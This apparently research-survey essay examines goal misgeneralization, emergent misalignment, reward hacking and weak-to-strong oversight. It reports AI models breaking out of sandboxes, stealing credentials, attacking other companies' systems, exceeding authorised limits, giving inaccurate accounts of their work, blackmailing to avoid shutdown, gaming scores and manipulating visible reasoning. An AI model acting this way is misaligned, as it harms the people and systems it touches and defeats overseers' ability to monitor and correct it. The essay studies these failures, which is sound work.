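Moving the coin makes the path to it differ from the path to the right-hand end of the level. Suppose an agent seeking the right-hand end misses the coin on 45% of the changed levels, and an agent seeking the coin misses it on 5%. Each miss then multiplies the odds that the agent is seeking the right-hand end rather than the coin by 9, and each coin collected multiplies them by about 0.58. Four misses in ten levels would multiply the odds by about 250.

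An agent with the wrong goal can still get a moderately high score, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 standard levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the trained agent might have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava and didn't get stuck.

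When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. But a designer can only make this fix after noticing that the coin never moves, and a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game, agents learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese always was. When the cheese varied within a small region around the corner, they kept using location as a guide, and they stopped only when the region was quite large.

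In another maze, the training target was a yellow line, and the test offered a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The trainers could have wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines, and the training was consistent with both, so we can't call either choice the correct generalization without knowing which they meant.

The CoinRun agents weren't trained on text, so they had no concept of what people want that training could have connected to their behavior. CoinRun therefore supports the claim that abilities can generalize when the intended goals don't, but testing the reply requires a pretrained model.

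### Finetuning on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give two rates of misaligned answers from the original study. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterward for showing interesting behavior, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better guide to how often the misalignment occurs. A control model finetuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so finetuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment.

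Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models. They finetuned each on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared it with a copy finetuned on secure code. They asked the models to finish sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

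Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs, and both were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which the rate of misalignment was well under 1%, though still about ten times the rate before finetuning. So emergent misalignment does occur, but it is far from universal.

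The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. By the last saved version before it became statistically significant, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can mostly avoid the problem by stopping training earlier. This is good evidence that a model can learn a bad skill without a bad goal. But stopping in time requires a test that detects the misalignment, and a model can pass such tests while misbehaving elsewhere.

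The results partly support the reply. The training data contained only code, so a model whose views on murder change as a result must already connect hidden security holes with other kinds of bad conduct. The reply relies on general concepts like this. But GPT-4o's conduct had followed the good side of that concept, and a short course of narrow training made it do so less reliably. Better pretraining did not prevent this in another experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Tice and colleagues compared models pretrained on four different mixtures of data, and narrow finetuning caused emergent misalignment in all of them, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

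### The same code for a good reason

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave an educational reason for wanting it. Most of the misalignment disappeared. One plausible explanation is that finetuning makes a model more like the kind of person who would have written the data. Someone who provides insecure code without warning is probably careless or malicious, whereas someone who writes it for a security class is being helpful.

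The two versions of the model behaved differently but were almost equally skilled. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained with the educational reason wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without it. When unrelated questions followed the one-line instruction "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small fraction of the educational models' answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. The educational reason had apparently confined most of the bad behavior to a particular context without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* similarly concludes that the educational version reduces misalignment to varying degrees but doesn't reliably eliminate it.

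A model can also infer a bad character from individually harmless examples. Owain Evans, whose team studies emergent misalignment, described a case in a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The training data listed one person's preferences, such as a favorite soup and composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began identifying as him. Even a supervisor who checked every label perfectly would have found nothing to correct.

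### From cheating on tests to attacking systems

The insecure code was written to study bad training data, but reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. In late 2025, Anthropic tested whether it spreads to other misconduct. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic's team first told a pretrained model about ways to cheat its reward and then ran reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. After this training, the model also turned to deception and sabotage.

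Strictly forbidding the hacks made this worse, while telling the model that hacking was acceptable made it better. The explanation for the educational code would fit here too. A model rewarded for cheating after people have told it not to is learning to defy them, but a model that cheats with permission is following instructions.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tried this at a much larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and stole credentials. It attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key, even after describing a target as real. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training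 never carried out an unauthorized attack.

But the model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misconduct would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand. Its misconduct spread widely across scored tasks, but not to everything else. In that respect the model resembles the CoinRun agent more than the models trained on insecure code. A high score and an honestly finished task usually go together, but when they didn't in training, the environments rewarded the score.

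The experiment supports the claim that errors in the reward shape a model's goals. It is weaker evidence about default generalization, because the training rewarded hacking. The model did generalize from cheating on tasks to attacking companies, which nobody had trained it to do. But the researchers chose the environments because they were hackable. A normal training run should contain fewer hacks, since developers try to prevent and detect them.

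### Does good conduct spread as easily?

If finetuning makes a model more like whoever would have produced the data, then broad generalization favors neither good nor bad conduct, and good conduct learned from narrow training should spread as readily as bad conduct. Evans and Qureshi also discussed this possibility, but there is less evidence for it.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then, to try to undo the resulting misalignment, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest behavior. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to almost zero, but the models still gave them occasionally when prompts resembled the insecure-code data. The good behavior had generalized to the questions researchers normally ask, but had not fully replaced the bad behavior in the setting where the models learned it.

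Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in its study of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. One problem it identified was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing, for example by treating the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not part of the training, so good conduct did generalize, though possibly not very far.

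OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* comes closest to a fair comparison. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on selected text, between pretraining and finetuning. In this stage, OpenAI trained one version of a model on documents about aligned behavior and another on documents about misaligned behavior. The two versions scored differently on tests close to those documents, but the difference shrank on less similar tests and nearly disappeared on realistic conversations and tasks.

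Most other experiments leave more room for training to worsen behavior than to improve it. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before finetuning, so narrow good training could not have improved its score, but bad training could have lowered it substantially. This difference in room for change may also help explain why Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that began better aligned deteriorated more. A fairer test would start with a model that misbehaves about half the time, then train one copy on narrow examples of good conduct and another on equally narrow examples of bad conduct.

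The results with an educational reason or permission to hack are the best evidence for neutrality, because the same code or the same cheating led to better or worse conduct depending on the context. But neutrality would count against the benign reading. If the data and rewards determine how a model's goals generalize, good conduct depends on their quality, which supervisors of superhuman systems would be least able to guarantee.

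### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, partly because it did not reliably stay within the limits users had set on what it could do. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI had also reduced "model laziness", its term for giving up when a task becomes difficult.

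A model might get better at hard tasks and worse at respecting limits because goals generalize less well than abilities, or because training rewarded finishing the task and didn't penalize overstepping enough. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. If training tipped that balance toward persistence, the model may simply have learned what earned reward. The observed behavior is about equally likely under both explanations, so it provides little evidence for one over the other.

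The public accounts don't include the information that would distinguish the two, such as how often the model overstepped, what its training rewarded, or how a version without the extra persistence behaved. OpenAI itself still had to investigate the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra help with the narrower question of whether such a model fails to notice the limits or notices them and goes on. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it through simulated security exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it was harmless or nobody had explicitly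 forbidden it. In those runs the model had the relevant concept but didn't act on it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

Even a developer with full access may not find where such behavior comes from. Anthropic searched for the source of Claude's biased reasoning in its training data and in models going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no definitive cause. The biased reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training environments weren't directly rewarding it. OpenAI could separate default tendencies from rewarded ones by training two copies of GPT-6.1 Astra from the same starting point, rewarding only one for persistence, and comparing how often each exceeds its authorization.

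## How much human supervision could good generalization replace?

For some tasks, a model trained on flawed labels or on labels for easy problems may learn what its trainers meant. Developers could then use fewer or cheaper labels. But they would still have to find out which tasks those are, so even the researchers most hopeful about generalization want people to keep checking the results.

### Replacement, combination and stopgap

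The most ambitious position is that good generalization could replace scalable oversight. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike writes that either approach could align superhuman models on its own if it worked perfectly, though he expects developers to use both. Wen and colleagues came closest to replacing human supervision in practice when they used internal coherence maximization (ICM) to train a Claude assistant without human preference labels. But they still want people to write the principles the model applies and check that it interprets them as intended.

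That check could take a lot of work. If a model misapplies a principle in one case out of 1,000, people who review 3,000 random cases still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. They can also review only the cases they are able to judge, and the model may do worse on the rest.

Leike thinks the two approaches complement each other. Ansh Radhakrishnan also argues this in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, saying that oversight makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong methods improve what the model learns from a supervisor who is still too weak. He thinks researchers should treat them as one field and test each against the other. In one of his combined methods, a person compares two responses after the model has criticized both, and records how confident they are in their choice. The reward model then trains only on the confident choices.

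Oversight also depends on generalization. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes training an assistant on tasks people can judge, using it to help them judge harder tasks, and repeating the process as tasks get harder. At each level, people have to know when to trust an assistant whose work they can't fully evaluate. Leike worries that a model might detect when a task is too hard for its supervisors to check and then act regardless of what they intend.

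Others see generalization as a stopgap. Burns and colleagues would ideally turn an elicited concept, such as whether code is safe, into a reward model that developers can train against. If the concept isn't reliable enough for that, people could still query it by hand and use the answers to develop a better method. It would need to work only until that method was ready.

Radhakrishnan also suggests that developers could gain time by training models in difficult fields where people can check the results, such as cryptography, and hoping that good performance carries over to alignment research. He suspects that alignment research may be no harder than cryptography, just less developed. The reward model that judged history answers well after training on programming is mild evidence that performance can carry over between fields, but history questions have known answers, unlike many questions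 in alignment research.

The approaches are less interchangeable if a model behaves well only when it expects its supervisors to catch misbehavior. Radhakrishnan describes a test in which one team trains copies of a model to undermine a supervision method, and the method's designers have to make it work anyway. Someone replying to his post predicts that some oversight methods will pass such tests but no weak-to-strong method will. Leike has a related objection to relying on generalization alone, which he calls a "leap of faith". He points out that a superhuman model would probably know when its trainers were doing this.

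### An argument in eight steps

One argument in online discussions of alignment research is that unsupervised methods like ICM could fill the gap between easy tasks that people can label and hard tasks that they can't label reliably. The goal is a model that stays helpful, harmless and honest on the hard tasks.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Good conduct is the most natural way to extend correct labels on easy tasks. | Mixed. Skills often extend to moderately harder tasks, but some reward models trained on correct labels preferred disobedient responses. |
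| 2. Easy labels alone don't produce good conduct on hard tasks. | Indirect. Easy training didn't help with the hardest chess puzzles, but that measures skill. |
| 3. Reliable labels on hard tasks cost too much. | A judgment about cost, plausible for a million-line program. |
| 4. Unreliable labels on hard tasks are affordable. | Also a judgment about cost, and easy to accept. |
| 5. Unreliable labels produce most of the ability that reliable ones would. | Often false for naive finetuning, especially on preferences. Better methods came close on some tasks. |
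| 6. A model trained to maximize unreliable labels will most naturally learn to exploit their flaws. | Some support. Models rewarded for cheating cheated elsewhere too, but researchers had chosen training tasks that were easy to cheat on. |
| 7. ICM produces most or all of the ability that reliable labels would. | Good results on small, familiar datasets, though others could not reproduce them with the published code. |
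| 8. ICM finds the most natural way to extend the concept. | Weak. Similar methods often follow whatever is most salient. |

The argument seems to require both that easy labels naturally lead to good conduct and that a model trained on them still falls short on hard tasks. Both can be true, despite the apparent conflict, if easy labels determine which concept a model learns but not how well that concept survives later training. A model might learn honesty from easy questions, then lose some of it when developers train it on hard ones using rewards that false answers can earn. ICM would replace those rewards with labels that contain no human mistakes to exploit.

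But if further training can weaken a concept that the model learned naturally, it can also weaken one that ICM elicited. The argument therefore works only if good conduct is natural enough for ICM to elicit but too fragile for labels on easy examples to secure.

The person who set out the argument thought its first and last steps were the weakest. The last step has some theoretical support. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyzes ICM and similar methods as a search for answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. It argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide for this search because it is the closest approximation to the process that generated the data.

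However, that process is largely people writing, and what people tend to write may differ from what is true or good. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this from a mixture of math problems and political opinions. A method that uses less compute than ICM, and often produces labels about as accurate, marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

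### What OpenAI's plan assumes

Burns and colleagues planned to align a model just capable enough to automate alignment research, then have it work out how to align much smarter systems. Using weak-to-strong methods for this requires six assumptions, and they don't take any of them for granted.

They assume that pretrained base models will be intelligent but will have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive their trainers. This assumption has held up fairly well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone causes catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. But he is more worried about extended reinforcement learning on tasks that reward gaining resources and influence. The assumption covers only the base model, and developers now do much more training after pretraining than they did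 in 2023.

The plan also needs a concept such as honesty to be natural to the model. Training has to be able to elicit it, and the model has to extend it to new cases as people would if they understood everything the model does. Having the concept isn't enough, as shown by models that followed political leaning when asked about facts. Burns and colleagues suggest eliciting several related concepts and checking that the answers are consistent. This would catch some failures, but not a mistake that all the concepts share.

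Two assumptions are about timing. Progress has to be gradual enough that people have somewhat superhuman models for a while before superintelligent ones, and those earlier models have to be good enough to solve the rest of the problem. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest that the gap between supervisor and student might be at most a factor of 10,000 in effective compute.

Leike puts the distance at four orders of magnitude, which he calls an educated guess. He roughly estimates that naive weak-to-strong training might cover one of them, and that the fact that judging work is easier than producing it might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or other methods would then have to cover the remaining one or two. The distance could be larger, because a model that beats human researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead of them at many. The OpenAI experiments spanned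 about seven orders of magnitude, but students at that distance often recovered less than half of the performance gap.

Opinions differ on how gradual progress will be. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Leike expects automated alignment researchers to emerge through many small improvements, so safeguards can improve along with them. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects that current progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He thinks jumps in ability over the next few years are likely to be at least as large as recent ones.

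Burns and colleagues also assume that developers can align a research model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard questions about human values. One objection is that the model may encounter those questions itself, and people would have no way to check its answers. Developers could restrict it to goals that few people dispute, such as curing diseases, but that might rule out alignment research.

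The remaining assumption is that elicited concepts will stay accurate under optimization, or that developers will need too little optimization for this to matter. If neither is true, optimization can amplify the errors that remain after a partial gain in accuracy.

### What happens to small errors under selection

If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong ceiling is 90%, a student with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.8 is right 84% of the time. It gets 16 answers in 100 wrong, six more than if it had been trained on correct labels. That error rate might be acceptable for one-off judgments, but developers use reward models to choose among responses and to train other models, and both uses favor responses that the reward model overrates.

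This happens even when the errors are random. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero. A response that scores 4 will have, on average, a true quality of 2 and an error of 2. Generating more responses raises the best score, and the error in that score grows along with the quality.

Systematic errors can do more damage. Suppose 1% of the programs an assistant writes contain a hidden security hole, and the reward model wrongly ranks those programs above all others. If it makes no other mistakes, it is right on about 98% of random pairs. If developers generate one program, it has a 1% chance of containing the hole. If they generate 10 and keep the one with the highest score, the chance is almost 10%. With 100 programs the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 the program they keep is nearly certain to contain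 the hole.

If the reward model instead underrated 1% of the good programs, its accuracy on pairs and its PGR would be about the same, but selection would do almost no harm because there would be plenty of other good programs to choose from.

Training an assistant against a reward model also produces responses unlike the ones the reward model learned from. Le and colleagues saw gains shrink or reverse on a second dataset of the same broad kind, and an assistant's responses could differ from the reward model's training data more than that second dataset differed from the first.

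The OpenAI experiments did not include such training, and the closest experiments since then used reward models trained in other ways:

- The evaluator that Sun and colleagues trained on easy math problems slightly raised accuracy on hard ones when it supplied the reward. They scored the results against known answers, so the gain can't be an error shared by two reward models.
- Wen and colleagues trained their Claude assistant for 250,000 episodes against a reward model built with ICM. On chat tasks it learned about 2.5 times as fast as an assistant trained against a reward model built from human labels. This could mean that the reward was clearer or that it was easier to exploit, and since another reward model did the scoring, the result can't settle which.
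- In an earlier version of that work, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku also did better than its human-supervised counterpart according to another preference model.

These results suggest that moderate training against such reward models doesn't ruin an assistant. To test weak supervision itself, researchers could train an assistant against a weakly supervised reward model on tasks with known answers and measure its accuracy regularly during training. If the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the assistant would be exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

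Some of Anthropic's automated researchers gamed the PGR scores they received, which shows how persistent such exploitation can be. The technical account reports that limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when agents were allowed about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents still gamed the score but used their submissions more carefully. On a coding task, one agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and used that to guess which were correct. Anthropic concluded that human oversight "remains essential".

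### What researchers held in 2025 and 2026

Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, is among the more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that automated audits found large improvements in Anthropic's models over six months of 2025. A modest amount of targeted training data nearly eliminated one kind of misconduct, which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. This supports the view that good conduct is easy to elicit when people can recognize the failure, although the models needed deliberate training. Leike adds that making an equally capable but malicious version of Claude would also be fairly easy.

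He describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, despite devoting much of its oversight research to them in 2025. He wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy. A reader replied that copies of one model would share the same errors of judgment, whereas human science relies on independent groups to catch each other's mistakes. The evidence that more accurate models make more similar mistakes provides some support for this objection.

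Hubinger also considers current models fairly well aligned, but thinks developers have not yet faced the problem of overseeing a system smarter than they are. He supports automating alignment research, but cautions that the automated researcher must be aligned first and that time could run out. He calls for work on scalable oversight and on predicting how models will generalize. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

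Pachocki rejects the assumption that AI systems follow human principles by default or extend them as people would. He thinks later training can undermine alignment drawn from pretraining, because a model that learns to achieve very hard objectives can adapt its good-sounding reasoning to fit them. Rewarding good behavior during reinforcement learning works well on average, but depends on how many situations the training covers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that their training was supposed to teach them.

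Pachocki thinks the ability to test whether alignment methods work is arguably more important now than the methods themselves. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading its models' written reasoning, but its evaluations indicate that this is becoming less dependable. Models now do more without writing down their reasoning, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write.
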